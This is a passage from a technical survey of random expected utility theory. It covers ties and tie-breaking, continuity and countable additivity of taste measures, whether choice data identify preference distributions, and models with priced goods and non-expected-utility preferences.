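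The correspondence also covers the population that Lu's condition excludes. Suppose again that 70 percent of people have the utility function (1, 0.3, 0) and 30 percent have (1, 0.6, 0), and that the menu contains x = (0.42, 0.2, 0.38) and y = (0.18, 0.6, 0.22). The set of best options is {x} with probability 0.7 and {x, y} with probability 0.3. When everyone has the second utility function, it is {x, y} with probability one, so ordinary expected utility is a special case. If the mixture halfway between x and y is also on the menu, it is among an indifferent person's best options too, so no assumption is needed about whether the person would take it.

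*Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020), an earlier version of the 2026 work, defined the correspondence for any finite list of prizes and for finitely additive measures. The 2026 version considers only money prizes and assumes that people prefer better chances of more money. Both versions use the definition to keep ties from interfering with a separate question, whether the distribution of preferences is unique.

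Sets of best options can also reveal how tastes are grouped. Suppose the prizes are a book, a ticket, wine and a pen. In one population, half the people like the book and the ticket equally and care for nothing else, and the other half feel the same about the wine and the pen. In another population, the pairs are book and wine, and ticket and pen. If everyone picks at random between their two favourites, each prize goes to a quarter of the people in both populations. But the correspondence distinguishes the populations from this one menu, because their sets of best options differ.

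### Why single choices do not contain the sets

A customer who buys the book may have preferred it to the ticket or been indifferent between them, and the purchase doesn't show which. With a fair tie-breaker, the measure in the running example gives the same choice probabilities in every menu as its dilation, which is a regular measure. Even unlimited data on single choices from every menu would therefore fit both measures, although {book, ticket} is the set of best options with probability 1/2 under the original measure and zero under the dilation.

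So an experimenter who wants the sets of best options has to collect them another way. The most direct is to let people name several options and give them one of these at random. Someone who names an option worse than their favourite risks receiving it, so a person who maximises expected utility names only best options. But an indifferent person loses nothing by naming just one of them, so the named set may be smaller than the true one.

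A small bonus for each additional option named would give indifferent people a reason to name them all, but it would also lead people who are nearly indifferent to do so. Suppose people choose between a coin flip for 100 dollars and a sure 40 dollars, the utility of 40 dollars is uniform between zero and one, and the bonus for naming both options is worth 0.001 on this scale. Before the bonus, naming both lowers expected utility by half the difference between the two options' utilities, since the person receives the worse option half the time. People therefore name both whenever the difference is below 0.002, which has probability 0.004, although the measure is regular and a true tie has probability zero. A smaller bonus reduces this error but also weakens the incentive to name every option.

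Another method is to add an explicit option for indifference, as Duffy and Smith (2024) do in *The random thickness of indifference*, an experiment on judging the lengths of lines. People may select this option for reasons other than a tie, for instance because they cannot decide. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) studies choices among money lotteries and describes behaviour by a set of lotteries that a participant might choose from each menu. It allows this set to be empty, whereas a random choice correspondence gives the empty set probability zero.

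Sets can also be constructed from repeated single choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take all the options a person chooses with positive probability. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) keeps only those with a significant probability, to leave out options that people choose by mistake or in a rush. Either method can recover the tied options if the person has one fixed preference and chooses at random only when indifferent, but not if tastes vary. Under the uniform measure, people choose each of the three prizes with probability of at least 1/4, so both methods would normally put all three in the set, although there are never any ties. Both methods also produce one set for each menu, whereas a random choice correspondence requires the probability of every possible set.

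The objection that using sets as data requires more information than people usually reveal is therefore correct as a point about measurement. It matters less for Lin's purpose, which is to find out what choices could reveal about preferences in principle. Deterministic choice theory makes the same idealisation when it takes as given the full sets of acceptable options, which are also rarely observed.

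Sets of best options can still be useful when the data are single choices, if we treat the sets as the model's prediction. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) does this for econometric models in which ties have positive probability. It assumes only that the observed choice lies in the random set of best options, and does not restrict how people choose from that set. In the running example, this gives the same upper bound of 11/16 on the book's share as before, so the measure would be wrong if three quarters of people took the book, however they broke their ties.

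## Whether broken ties are compatible with continuity and countable additivity

Tie-broken choices satisfy the same four axioms as choices without ties, so those axioms give no reason to prefer one account of a person's behaviour to the other. The two accounts differ once we replace mixture continuity with continuity, which requires choice probabilities to vary continuously with the menu itself. If people's tastes produce ties with positive probability, their choices violate continuity however they break the ties, unless the ties come from complete indifference.

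### Theorem 3

Two menus are close if every lottery in each menu is near some lottery in the other. A random choice rule is continuous if, whenever a sequence of menus approaches a menu D, the probability of choosing a lottery close to x approaches ρ(x,D) for each x in D. The definition refers to lotteries close to x because x may not belong to any menu in the sequence.

Theorem 3 of Gul and Pesendorfer strengthens both sides of Theorem 2, replacing mixture continuity with continuity and requiring the measure μ to be countably additive. A rule is monotone, linear, extreme and continuous if and only if it comes from a regular, countably additive μ through the same formula, ρ(x,D) = μ(N(D,x)).

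### Mixing a menu and turning it

With three prizes, a menu spans a polygon, and the wedge of tastes for which a corner is best depends only on the directions of the two edges that meet there. When we mix two menus, the new polygon has edges parallel to the edges of both. Changing the weights changes the lengths of these edges but not their directions, so the wedges stay the same until one weight reaches zero and some edges vanish. Mixture continuity therefore restricts behaviour only where a weight reaches zero.

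A small change to a single lottery does change the direction of edges. Consider the choice between the coin flip for 100 dollars and a sure 40 dollars, and write a taste as (1, m, 0), the utilities of 100, 40 and 0 dollars. Raising the chance of winning from 50 to 50.1 percent moves the indifferent taste from m = 0.5 to m = 0.501. If m is uniform between zero and one, the gamble's share rises from 0.5 to 0.501. If everyone has m = 0.5, its share is 1 at 50.1 percent and 0 at 49.9 percent. However these people break the tie at exactly 50 percent, their choice probabilities jump on at least one side.

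The jump is as large as the probability of the tie. In the group of 200 people, 60 cared only about average winnings, and a fair tie-breaker gave the riskier of two lotteries with the same average an expected share of 55 percent. Raising the riskier lottery's average by one cent increases its share to 70 percent, and lowering it by one cent reduces its share to 40 percent, provided the cent changes nobody else's mind.

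### A lottery that loses all its probability in the limit

In the example with two lotteries, a tie-breaker that always favours the gamble avoids the jump as the chance falls towards 50 percent from above. A menu of three lotteries rules out every tie-breaker with one sequence. The menu contains 40 dollars for certain, the coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing, and the lottery

(1/4 + 1/k, 1/2, 1/4 − 1/k), with k at least 4.

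Under the utility function (1, 1/2, 0), the sure 40 dollars and the coin flip are worth 1/2 each, and the third lottery is worth 1/2 + 1/k, so the person chooses the third lottery with probability 1 for every k. As k grows, this lottery approaches (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the even mixture of the other two. In the limit menu all three lotteries are worth 1/2, and extremeness gives the mixture probability 0.

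For tastes of the form (1, m, 0), the third lottery is best exactly when m lies within 2/k of 1/2. The table compares the person in the example with a population in which m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| k | Third lottery | Its probability, m uniform | Its probability, m always 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | (0.375, 0.5, 0.125) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40 | (0.275, 0.5, 0.225) | 0.1 | 1 |
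| 400 | (0.2525, 0.5, 0.2475) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Limit | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0 |

As k grows, the band of tastes around one half shrinks to a point. Its probability goes to zero under the uniform distribution, but it equals one for every k under a point mass at one half.

The supplement extends the example to any measure that gives ties positive probability and complete indifference zero probability. If two lotteries tie with positive probability, we can divide the tied utility functions into finitely many cones, each so narrow that a single small change to a lottery improves it under every utility function in the cone. At least one of these cones has positive probability. We then add a third option, the midpoint of the two lotteries, improved slightly for that cone. However small the improvement, this option is chosen with at least the probability of the cone, but the midpoint itself is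 chosen with probability zero.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose first that μ is regular and countably additive, and that a sequence of menus approaches D. Take a utility function u with a single best lottery x in D. Small changes to lotteries change expected utilities only slightly, so from some menu onwards, the best lottery under u is close to x. Say that u has settled by that menu. The set of utility functions that have settled by the k-th menu grows with k, and each utility function with a single best lottery in D eventually joins it. Since μ is regular, these functions have probability one. Countable additivity implies that the probability of a growing sequence of sets approaches the probability of their union, so the probability that a utility function has settled by the k-th menu approaches one, and the choice probabilities converge.

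This last step fails if μ is only finitely additive. Under the measure described earlier, m exceeds one half by some amount t, and t is smaller than any given positive number with probability one. In the sequence of menus in the table, a person with excess t stops choosing the third lottery only when 2/k is below t. Everyone therefore stops eventually, but for every k the probability that a person has stopped is zero.

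For the converse, suppose a rule is continuous, monotone, linear and extreme. Continuity implies mixture continuity, so Theorem 2 gives a regular, finitely additive μ, and we need to show that μ is countably additive. With three prizes, we cut the circle of directions into an infinite sequence of pieces, each a wedge or a single direction. By finite additivity, the probabilities of the pieces sum to at most one.

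To show that the pieces' probabilities sum to at least one, we widen every piece a little. Moving a lottery slightly outwards from the others sharpens its corner and widens its wedge, and by continuity a small enough move raises its probability by as little as we like. If a piece is a single direction, it has probability zero, and menus like those in the table enclose it in wedges whose probability tends to zero. We can therefore widen the first piece so that its probability rises by less than ε/2, the second so that its probability rises by less than ε/4, and so on, which keeps the total increase below ε. The widened pieces overlap and leave no gaps, and because the circle is compact, finitely many of them cover it. By finite additivity, the probabilities of these sum to at least one, so the original probabilities sum to more than 1 − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the original probabilities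 sum to one. The same method works for other sets and, with a sphere in place of the circle, for more prizes.

### The dilation of a single utility function

Theorem S3 shows that for any tie-broken choices, some regular measure reproduces them. For a person whose utility is always u = (1, 1/2, 0) and who breaks ties fairly, Gul and Pesendorfer construct this measure, the dilation of u, explicitly. It gives a wedge probability 1 if u is in the wedge's interior, 1/2 if u is on one of its edges, and 0 otherwise. Each individual direction, including that of u, has probability 0.

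The measure puts half of its mass immediately on each side of u and none on u itself, and it matches the person's choices in every menu. If one lottery is uniquely best under u, then u lies inside that lottery's wedge, so the lottery gets probability 1. If several lotteries tie for best, they lie on a segment, and u is on the edge between the wedges of the segment's two endpoints. Each endpoint therefore gets probability 1/2. A lottery between the endpoints is best only in the direction u, so it gets probability 0.

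For each n, consider the wedge of tastes (1, m, 0) with m between 1/2 + 1/n and 1, together with their positive multiples. The wedge runs from m = 0.75 to m = 1 for n = 4, and from m = 0.51 to m = 1 for n = 100. None of these wedges touches u, so each has probability zero. Their union is the wedge of all tastes with m above 1/2 and at most 1, which has u on its edge and therefore has probability 1/2. This violates countable additivity, which requires the union of an increasing sequence of sets with probability zero to have probability zero.

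A different tie-breaker does not help. If the person always takes the end of the segment with the higher chance of 40 dollars, the dilation is the finitely additive measure described earlier, which puts all its mass immediately above m = 1/2.

### Theorem S4 and complete indifference

Theorem S4 is the general result that if μ is not regular and gives complete indifference probability zero, then no dilation of μ is countably additive. A dilation is always regular, so if one were countably additive, Theorem 3 would imply that its choices are continuous. But μ with a tie-breaker produces the same choices, and the improved midpoint shows that they are not continuous.

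The theorem excludes complete indifference because the argument needs a small change that the tied people prefer. Someone with u = (0, 0, 0) prefers no change, so no slight improvement to a lottery makes them choose it with certainty. As before, if the tie-breaking utility v is uniform over directions, this person behaves like someone with a uniform u and no ties, so the dilation is the uniform measure, which is countably additive. The exception is narrow, because if μ gives probability 0.5 to complete indifference and 0.5 to (1, 1/2, 0), the third lottery in the table has a probability of at least 0.5 for every k but zero in the limit.

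### Is continuity a reasonable axiom?

Ordinary expected utility over three or more prizes violates continuity, so continuity is an odd axiom for a theory that generalises expected utility. Ma (2018), in *Random Expected Utility Theory with a Continuum of Prizes*, compares continuity to a standard property of deterministic preferences. If each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second. Every expected-utility function over finitely many prizes has this property, including (1, 1/2, 0). In the example, the third lottery is best for every k and its limit is still among the best, as the property requires. The choice probabilities still jump, so the comparison fails when there are ties.

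A one-sided version of continuity holds even with tied tastes. If μ is countably additive, whether regular or not, and a sequence of menus approaches D, then in the limit the probability of choosing something close to x cannot exceed μ(N(D,x)), because a utility function for which x is not among the best in D eventually stops selecting lotteries near x. In the example the bound is 1, so the third lottery's probability of 1 does not violate it. This version is closer to deterministic continuity because it concerns the set of best options, which is what Lin takes as the observation.

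Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Supplement to "Dynamic Random Utility"*, weaken the axiom differently, requiring continuity only across menus without ties. They identify these menus from behaviour. A menu has no ties if the choice probabilities do not jump when we mix a small amount of other lotteries into its members. For a person with m = 1/2, the menu of the coin flip and the sure 40 dollars fails this test, since mixing a little of the sure 100 dollars into the coin flip makes the person take the flip every time. With finitely many prizes, every rule from finitely many tastes with tie-breakers satisfies the weaker axiom, and so does ordinary expected utility.

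The strongest reason to want full continuity is that small errors in measuring a menu would then cause only small errors in the forecast. But exact indifference produces abrupt responses. If two shops sell the same item at the same price, a one-cent discount at one of them can attract every customer who notices it, and a fully continuous model cannot describe this behaviour.

Finite data cannot settle the question. Suppose that m is uniform between 0.499 and 0.501 rather than exactly 0.5. This measure is regular and countably additive, and the third lottery's probability is 1 up to k = 2,000 and then falls smoothly, reaching 0.5 at k = 4,000. For any finite list of menus, a uniform distribution on a narrow enough interval around 0.5 gives exactly the same choice probabilities as m = 0.5 with a fair tie-breaker. Analysts who insist on countable additivity can therefore always replace indifference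 with near-indifference, but they must then choose the interval's width, and the choices only put an upper limit on it.

### What a finitely additive measure describes

Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that a dilation is typically not countably additive. How much this matters depends on whether we take the measure literally, as a description of how tastes vary.

Taken literally, the dilation is hard to interpret. Any taste a draw could produce, other than u, lies at some positive distance from u and so belongs to a wedge that has probability zero. The taste u also has probability zero. Any real procedure for selecting a taste, such as sampling a person from a population, has a countably additive distribution, so no such procedure could draw tastes from the dilation. Under a countably additive regular measure, a tie also has probability zero across any infinite list of menus fixed in advance,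 but the dilation does not guarantee this. Suppose the list contains every choice between a sure 40 dollars and a gamble that pays 100 dollars with a rational probability. The dilation is compatible with m always being rational, in which case every draw ties in one of these menus.

The measure makes more sense as shorthand for the two-stage procedure. Frick and colleagues use finitely additive measures in this way. They define a measure's support as the set of utility functions for which every open set around the function in the algebra has positive probability. The support always contains complete indifference. For the dilation, its only other members are u and its positive multiples, although their probability is zero. When the support contains finitely many tastes, Frick and colleagues separate them with non-overlapping cones. Each cone's probability is the probability of its taste, and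 the measure within the cone is that taste's tie-breaker.

Infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number, also describe this behaviour. Breaking ties in u by v amounts to maximising u + εv, where ε is infinitesimal. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* describes countable additivity as "essentially a continuity condition" and shows how decisions jump without it. Suppose an event A has probability 1/3 − ε, and the events U₁, U₂ and so on grow towards an event U with probability 1/3. The probability of each Uₙ is below 1/3 by an ordinary positive amount, so someone who wants to bet on the likelier event prefers A to every Uₙ but prefers U to A. As in the table, the jump occurs because an infinitesimal difference matters only after all the ordinary differences have vanished.

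### Any amount of money as a prize

All the results so far assume finitely many prizes. Ma allows any amount from zero to some maximum, so a lottery is a probability distribution over an interval, and a taste is a continuous function of money with value zero at zero dollars. Theorem 2 still holds, with a regular measure over these functions, and only one such measure fits a given rule. Ma needs a new construction to show that regular measures exist, because a space with infinitely many dimensions has no useful notion of volume. The construction uses Gaussian measures, which generalize the bell curve to infinitely many dimensions and, like volume, can give every hyperplane probability zero.

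Countable additivity is harder to obtain, because the proof of Theorem 3 uses the compactness of the sphere of tastes, and spheres in infinitely many dimensions are not compact. Ma therefore admits only utility functions with a continuous derivative. Under this restriction, Ma's Theorem 4.1 is the counterpart of Theorem 3. Continuity again replaces mixture continuity, and the regular measure is countably additive. Ma defends the restriction on economic grounds, citing Nakamura's result that a risk-averse person who likes small favourable risks must have a differentiable utility function.

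The theorem is right that a regular, countably additive measure produces continuous choices, by the same argument about utility functions that eventually settle. The converse fails as stated because Ma measures the distance between lotteries by total variation. Under that distance, a sure 39.99 dollars is as far from a sure 40 dollars as a sure 10 dollars is, so continuity doesn't limit how abruptly utility may change with the amount of money.

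Ma's appendix contains a suitable counterexample, a smoothly varying family of utility functions that all jump upwards at half the maximum prize. Ma uses it to show that the measure is no longer unique once discontinuous functions are allowed. If the maximum is 80 dollars, the jump is at 40. Everyone in this population prefers 40 dollars to nothing, and prefers a coin flip between 40 dollars and nothing to any sure amount below 40. Their choices are monotone, linear and extreme, and because the utility functions are bounded, the choices are also continuous in Ma's sense.

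Suppose that a countably additive measure over continuous utility functions produced the same choices. For every whole number n, it would have to give probability one to preferring the coin flip to a sure 40 − 1/n dollars. By countable additivity, all of these preferences would then hold together with probability one. But no utility function in the model can have all of them, because a continuous utility function that ranks 40 dollars above nothing also ranks 40 − 1/n dollars above the coin flip once n is large enough. Ma's proof goes wrong where it treats a set of differentiable functions as compact, although such functions can converge to one with a kink.

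This particular counterexample fails under a distance that treats 39.99 dollars as close to 40. Frick and colleagues use such a distance, the Prokhorov metric, for rules that come from finitely many utility functions with tie-breakers. They prove that such a rule is continuous across menus without ties if and only if each of its utility functions is continuous.

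## Whether tastes can be recovered from choices when ties occur

A measure with broken ties and its regular dilation produce the same choices in every menu, so choices alone cannot show which is right. Gul and Pesendorfer prove uniqueness only among regular measures, so their result does not resolve this ambiguity. One can instead allow ties but require countable additivity, which excludes the dilation. Choices then reveal the whole distribution of tastes, provided nobody is indifferent among all the prizes, but they do not always reveal how people break ties.

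### From choices to the distribution of tastes

To see how Lin's proof for money prizes works, suppose the prizes are 30, 20, 10 and 0 dollars. If we set the utility of 30 dollars to one and the utility of 0 dollars to zero, a taste consists of two numbers, the utility a of 10 dollars and the utility b of 20 dollars.

Let x be the lottery that gives each prize with probability 1/4. Any lottery that gives every prize some chance would do, because it leaves room for a small change in every direction. To get a second lottery y, raise the chance of 10 dollars by εr and the chance of 20 dollars by εs, and lower the chance of 30 dollars by εt. The chance of nothing absorbs the difference. The expected utility of y minus that of x is then

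ε(ra + sb − t)

People therefore prefer x exactly when ra + sb is less than t. The share who choose x is the probability that this sum is below t, so varying t with r and s fixed gives the sum's distribution. Since r and s can be any numbers, we can recover the distribution of every weighted sum of a and b from choices between x and its neighbours.

The separate distributions of a and b would not be enough. Suppose that in one population half the people have a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, and the other half have a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. In a second population, half have a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, and half have a = 0.5 and b = 0.6. Each utility has the same distribution in both populations. With r = s = 1, t = 1.2 and ε = 0.1, the lottery y gives 30, 20, 10 and 0 dollars with probabilities 0.13, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.17. Half of the first population chooses x, because a + b is either 0.9 or 1.3, while everyone in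 the second chooses x, because a + b is always 1.1.

By the Cramér-Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of several random numbers determine their joint distribution, which completes the proof. For two random numbers a and b, the theorem holds because the averages of exp(i(ra + sb)) for all r and s determine the joint distribution, and each average depends only on the distribution of ra + sb.

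### A tie appears as a jump

Suppose 30 percent of people care only about average winnings, so their utility m from 40 dollars is 0.4. For everyone else, m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Everyone chooses between a sure 40 dollars and a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability p.

| Chance of winning 100 dollars | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.39 | 0.273 |
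| 0.40 | between 0.28 and 0.58 |
| 0.41 | 0.587 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 |

The share rises smoothly except at p = 0.4, where it jumps by 0.3. We can infer which taste produces a tie from where the jump occurs, and how common that taste is from the jump's height. The share at exactly 0.4 depends on how people break the tie, and is 0.43 if they toss a fair coin.

The dilation predicts the same jump, so we need countable additivity to interpret the jump as a tie. Every interval around 0.4, however narrow, has a probability of at least 0.3. Under a countably additive measure, the probabilities of shrinking intervals approach the probability of the point they shrink to, so m = 0.4 must have probability 0.3.

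With four or more prizes, a single jump need not come from a single taste. If nobody cares about the colour of a mug, the difference between the utilities of a red and a blue mug is always zero, so its distribution jumps from 0 to 1 there, even though the value of a mug can vary smoothly from person to person. But a taste that has positive probability causes a jump for every choice of weights.

### Arbitrary tie-breaking

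Lin's proof assumes that we observe the whole set of each person's best options. If we observe only the option each person chooses, the share choosing x may include some people who are indifferent between x and y. The proof still holds, whatever rule people use to break ties. Cheung and Wang prove a parallel result for random beliefs, and their argument also applies to random utilities.

Suppose two countably additive measures, μ and μ′, each with its own tie-breaking rule, lead to the same shares in every menu of two lotteries. The rules may vary with the menu and with people's tastes, as long as people always take one of their best options. Write S for the weighted sum ra + sb. Everyone with S below t chooses x and everyone with S above t chooses y, so

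μ(S < t) ≤ share choosing x ≤ μ(S ≤ t)

The same bounds hold for μ′. The two bounds for μ differ only at values of t that S equals with positive probability. There are at most countably many such values, because for each whole number n, at most n of them can have a probability of 1/n or more. The same is true for μ′. At every t outside these two sets, the share equals both μ(S ≤ t) and μ′(S ≤ t).

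The exceptional values include all the ties, but there are non-exceptional values arbitrarily close above any t. As these values fall towards t, the probability that S is at most each of them approaches the probability that S is at most t, by countable additivity. The distribution of S is therefore the same under both measures. Since this holds for all weights r and s, the Cramér-Wold theorem implies that μ = μ′.

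The argument uses only a small part of the assumption that people prefer more money to less. It needs one pair of prizes that everyone ranks strictly and in the same order, so that we can set the utilities of those two prizes to one and zero. The other utilities can be any numbers.

Without such a pair, menus of two lotteries may not be enough to recover tastes. Suppose half of all people have the utility function (1, 0.6, 0) over a book, a concert ticket and a bottle of wine, and half have the opposite, (−1, −0.6, 0). If they break ties fairly, each lottery gets half the choices in every menu of two, as it would under the uniform measure over directions. But when all three prizes are offered for sure, half of these people choose the book and half the wine, whereas under the uniform measure 3/8 choose the book, 3/8 the ticket and 1/4 the wine.

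Larger menus always separate such cases if complete indifference has probability zero. A randomly selected line or hyperplane through the origin contains any given taste with probability zero, so almost every such boundary has probability zero under a countably additive μ. If all the boundaries of a menu's cones have probability zero, ties do not matter, and the choice probabilities equal the probabilities of the cones. There are enough of these cones to determine μ. The argument suits Ahn and Sarver's space of tastes, which has exactly one utility function for each taste other than complete indifference.

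A countably additive measure of this kind also exists for every rule that satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's four axioms. We can take the regular measure from their theorem and move any mass that lies infinitely close to a taste onto the taste itself. Formally, the regular measure gives every continuous function of the direction an average, and a theorem of Riesz provides a countably additive measure with the same averages. With a suitable way of breaking ties in each menu, this measure reproduces the choices. The same behaviour therefore has one description without ties and one with countable additivity, and the two coincide when the choices are continuous.

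The tie-breaking rule may remain unknown even when we know μ. Suppose half of all people prefer any mug to a pen, half prefer the pen, and nobody cares about the colour of a mug. If half choose red from a menu of one red mug and one blue mug, the mug lovers may all have taken red and the pen lovers blue, or the reverse. Cheung and Wang allow the rule to change between menus, so choices from other menus would not help us find out which happened.

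### Complete indifference and partial recovery

Piermont studies random expected utility with a tie-breaking rule and reaches a weaker conclusion, characterising the set of random expected utility models that could have produced the choices. Yang and Kopylov describe the result as a joint consistency condition on a measure and a choice rule, which does not identify the measure from the choices.

This is compatible with the derivation above, which excludes two kinds of measure. If we admit measures that are only finitely additive, a dilation can fit the choices as well as the measure with ties does. If we admit complete indifference, many countably additive measures can fit too. For example, if choices match the uniform measure over directions, it could be that nobody is indifferent, that 40 percent of people are indifferent to everything and break ties with a second utility function v drawn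 from the same uniform measure, or that everyone is indifferent and breaks ties this way.

In general, let ν be the measure we recover by excluding complete indifference. Any part of ν can be moved to complete indifference without changing the choices, because people who are indifferent to everything can behave as if they had the tastes we removed. The measures obtained this way are the only countably additive ones that fit. If a measure gave some cone of tastes more probability than ν does, too many people would have to choose the cone's lottery from the corresponding menu. So the data put no upper limit on indifference, and the natural question is how little of it could explain the choices.

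Piermont finds the model with the least indifference for choice rules that break ties in favour of strict convex combinations, or mixtures, of the tied options. An example suggests why such rules are informative. Suppose μ draws a utility uniformly over directions with probability one half and otherwise draws (1, 1, 0). The menu contains the book, the ticket, the wine and an equal-chance mixture of the book and the ticket. If people who are indifferent between the book and the ticket always take the mixture, the choice probabilities are 3/16 for the book, 3/16 for the ticket, 1/8 for the wine and 1/2 for the mixture. A mixture can never be the only best option, so these choices reveal that at least half of all draws produce a tie. Choices would not reveal this if people broke ties by picking the book or the ticket.

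Piermont's proofs use a "choice capacity", which represents how often people choose by strict maximisation. In the menu of the three sure prizes, the book is strictly best with probability 3/16, and so is the ticket. But the probability that the wine is strictly worse than the better of the two is 7/8. The capacity is not additive, since 3/16 + 3/16 is only 3/8, and the remaining 1/2 is the probability that the book and the ticket tie for best.

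### Goods with prices

Yang and Kopylov study a model in which choices reveal the distribution of tastes more directly. A person chooses among goods numbered from 0 to n, each with a price, and the utility of a purchase is the good's value minus its price. Good 0 has value zero and can stand for buying nothing. If several options tie for best, the person takes the one with the lowest number, so someone indifferent between buying and not buying does not buy.

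Suppose there is one good, which half of all buyers value at 3 dollars and half at 5. Everyone buys at a price below 3. From 3 up to but not including 5, half decline, and at 5 or more everyone declines. The share who decline at a price c is the share whose value is at most c, which is the distribution function of values at c.

With more goods, the share of buyers who buy nothing at given prices is the joint distribution function of the values at those prices. Suppose half of all buyers value a mug at 3 and a pen at 5, and the other half value the mug at 5 and the pen at 3. If both cost 4, everyone buys something. If instead half valued both goods at 3 and half valued both at 5, half would buy nothing. If each good were sold on its own, its sales would be the same in both populations. Each menu gives one point of the joint distribution function, so there is no need to recover the distribution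 from weighted sums using the Cramér-Wold theorem.

The formula is simple because indifferent people always choose good 0. If they bought the good instead, nobody would decline at a price of exactly 3, and half would decline at exactly 5. We would then have to find the distribution function at 3 from prices slightly above 3, as in the derivation for lotteries.

Assuming that everyone values money also makes recovery easier. It fixes the scale of utility, so a taste is a list of values, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's tastes are directions on a sphere. For lotteries, setting the utilities of two prizes to zero and one fixes the scale. One of Yang and Kopylov's axioms, Archimedean continuity, ensures that people value money. It requires them to reject a good if another is sufficiently cheaper, which excludes anyone who would take the same good at any price.

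A finite population always produces ties in this model, even with a single good, because every buyer's value is also a possible price. In the example, half the buyers are indifferent at 3 dollars, so without a tie-breaker the recipe gives a probability of 1 for buying and 1/2 for declining.

Yang and Kopylov prove that the measure in their model is regular exactly when demand varies continuously with prices. The measure has finitely many values exactly when the choice probabilities do, so no population can have both continuous demand and finitely many choice probabilities. Complete data also reveal the tie-breaking rule. If people with the value 3 tossed a coin at a price of 3, a tiny price increase would raise the share of them who decline from one half to one, but under the lowest-number rule that share would not change.

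Choices at finitely many prices determine neither the rule nor the measure. Suppose nobody declines at 2 dollars, half decline at 4 and everyone declines at 6. Half the buyers may value the good at 3 and half at 5, or their values may be uniform between 2 and 6. Yang and Kopylov prove that whenever their model fits finite data, some measure without ties fits, and so does some measure with finitely many values. In this example, the average value could be anything from just above 3 to 5, which matters for estimating how much the good benefits its buyers.

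### Preferences that are not expected utility

If people do not maximize expected utility, the distribution of their preferences may be impossible to recover even without ties. Lin considers three models in which indifference curves are still straight lines but need not be parallel. In all three, the earlier argument still shows that the distribution of the indifference line through a given lottery can be recovered from choices between that lottery and its neighbours. The bounds on tie-breaking also still apply. It is harder to tell which lines through different lotteries belong to the same preference, because they need not be parallel as they would be under expected utility.

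In Gul's 1991 model of disappointment aversion, a person compares each prize with the value of the whole lottery, and gives prizes below that value 1 + β times as much weight as those above it. If 100 dollars has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, someone with β = 1 values a coin flip for 100 dollars at 1/3, while expected utility, the case β = 0, gives 1/2. Lin proves that choices determine the joint distribution of β and the utilities.

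To see how, take a lottery that gives 100 dollars with probability a and otherwise 40. Suppose one percentage point of chance moves from 40 dollars to nothing. The number of points that would have to move from 40 to 100 dollars to compensate a person is

(m / (1 − m)) · (1 + β(1 − a))

For someone with m = 0.4 and β = 1, this rate is 4/3 near the sure 40 dollars and 2/3 near the sure 100. An expected-utility maximiser has the same rate everywhere. Between the two ends, the rate is a weighted average of the end rates, with weights 1 − a and a, so choices reveal the distribution of every such average. Because the rates are positive, Lin can recover the joint distribution of the end rates using Laplace transforms, which need only positive weights, whereas the Cramér-Wold theorem also requires negative ones. This joint distribution then gives that of m and β.

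Recovery fails for the broader class of betweenness preferences, which requires only that indifference sets be flat. Lin gives a numerical example in the 2020 version. It uses weighted utility, in which each prize has a utility and a weight, and a lottery's value is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by each prize's chance times its weight. Prizes of 100 dollars, 40 dollars and nothing have utilities 1, 1/2 and 0. The weight of 40 dollars is 1/2 for half of all people and 2 for the other half, and the other prizes have weight 1. The table applies these values to four lotteries.

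| Lottery | Value if the weight is 1/2 | Value if the weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 100 dollars | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 or 40 dollars, equal chances | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 25% chance of 100 dollars | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 dollars or nothing, equal chances | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The population splits evenly when offered the top two lotteries, and also when offered the bottom two. Nobody chooses both the 75 percent chance and the 25 percent chance.

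Suppose that half of all people rank lotteries worth at least 0.5 by the weight 1/2 and all others by the weight 2, and that the other half do the reverse. The same lotteries are worth at least 0.5 under both weights, so the shares in every menu do not change. But half of this population takes both the 75 percent and the 25 percent chance. The shares in each menu cannot distinguish the two populations, though seeing the same people choose from both menus would. This problem does not arise under expected utility because a mixture of the two menus would reveal these joint choices.

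The preferences in the second population are not weighted utility. When everyone has weighted utility, Lin proves that choice probabilities determine the distribution of tastes with three money prizes, but not with four or more. With four prizes, a weighted utility has four free parameters, two utilities and two weights, while the indifference plane through any one lottery depends on only two numbers. Lin constructs two different smooth densities over the parameters under which these two numbers have the same distribution at every lottery, so the choice probabilities are identical in every menu. Ties have probability zero under both densities, so they do not cause the failure.

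If people need not prefer more money to less, random choices can look like expected utility even when nobody maximises it. In another of Lin's examples, everyone has a weighted utility over lotteries with three prizes, and each person's indifference lines all meet at one point outside the triangle of lotteries. That point is drawn uniformly from a circle around the triangle, and preference increases clockwise or anticlockwise around the point with equal probability.

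Consider a menu of three lotteries with an angle of α degrees at the lottery p. Two lines that cross at this angle inside a circle cut off arcs that total 2α degrees. The indifference line through p therefore passes between the other two lotteries with probability α/180, in which case one of them is better than p. Otherwise both lie on the same side of the line, and p is best half of the time. People therefore choose p with probability (180 − α)/360, the same as under the uniform measure over expected-utility functions. So choices that satisfy all of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms do not prove that any individual maximises expected utility.

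## What experiments show about indifference, mixtures and the axioms

No finite set of choices can show that ties have probability zero, because near-indifference can always be mistaken for indifference. Experiments can still show whether indifference plausibly explains people's choices and whether people break ties as Gul and Pesendorfer assume. They also test monotonicity, linearity and extremeness, and several results are hard to reconcile with random expected utility, with or without ties.

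### Switching between repeated choices

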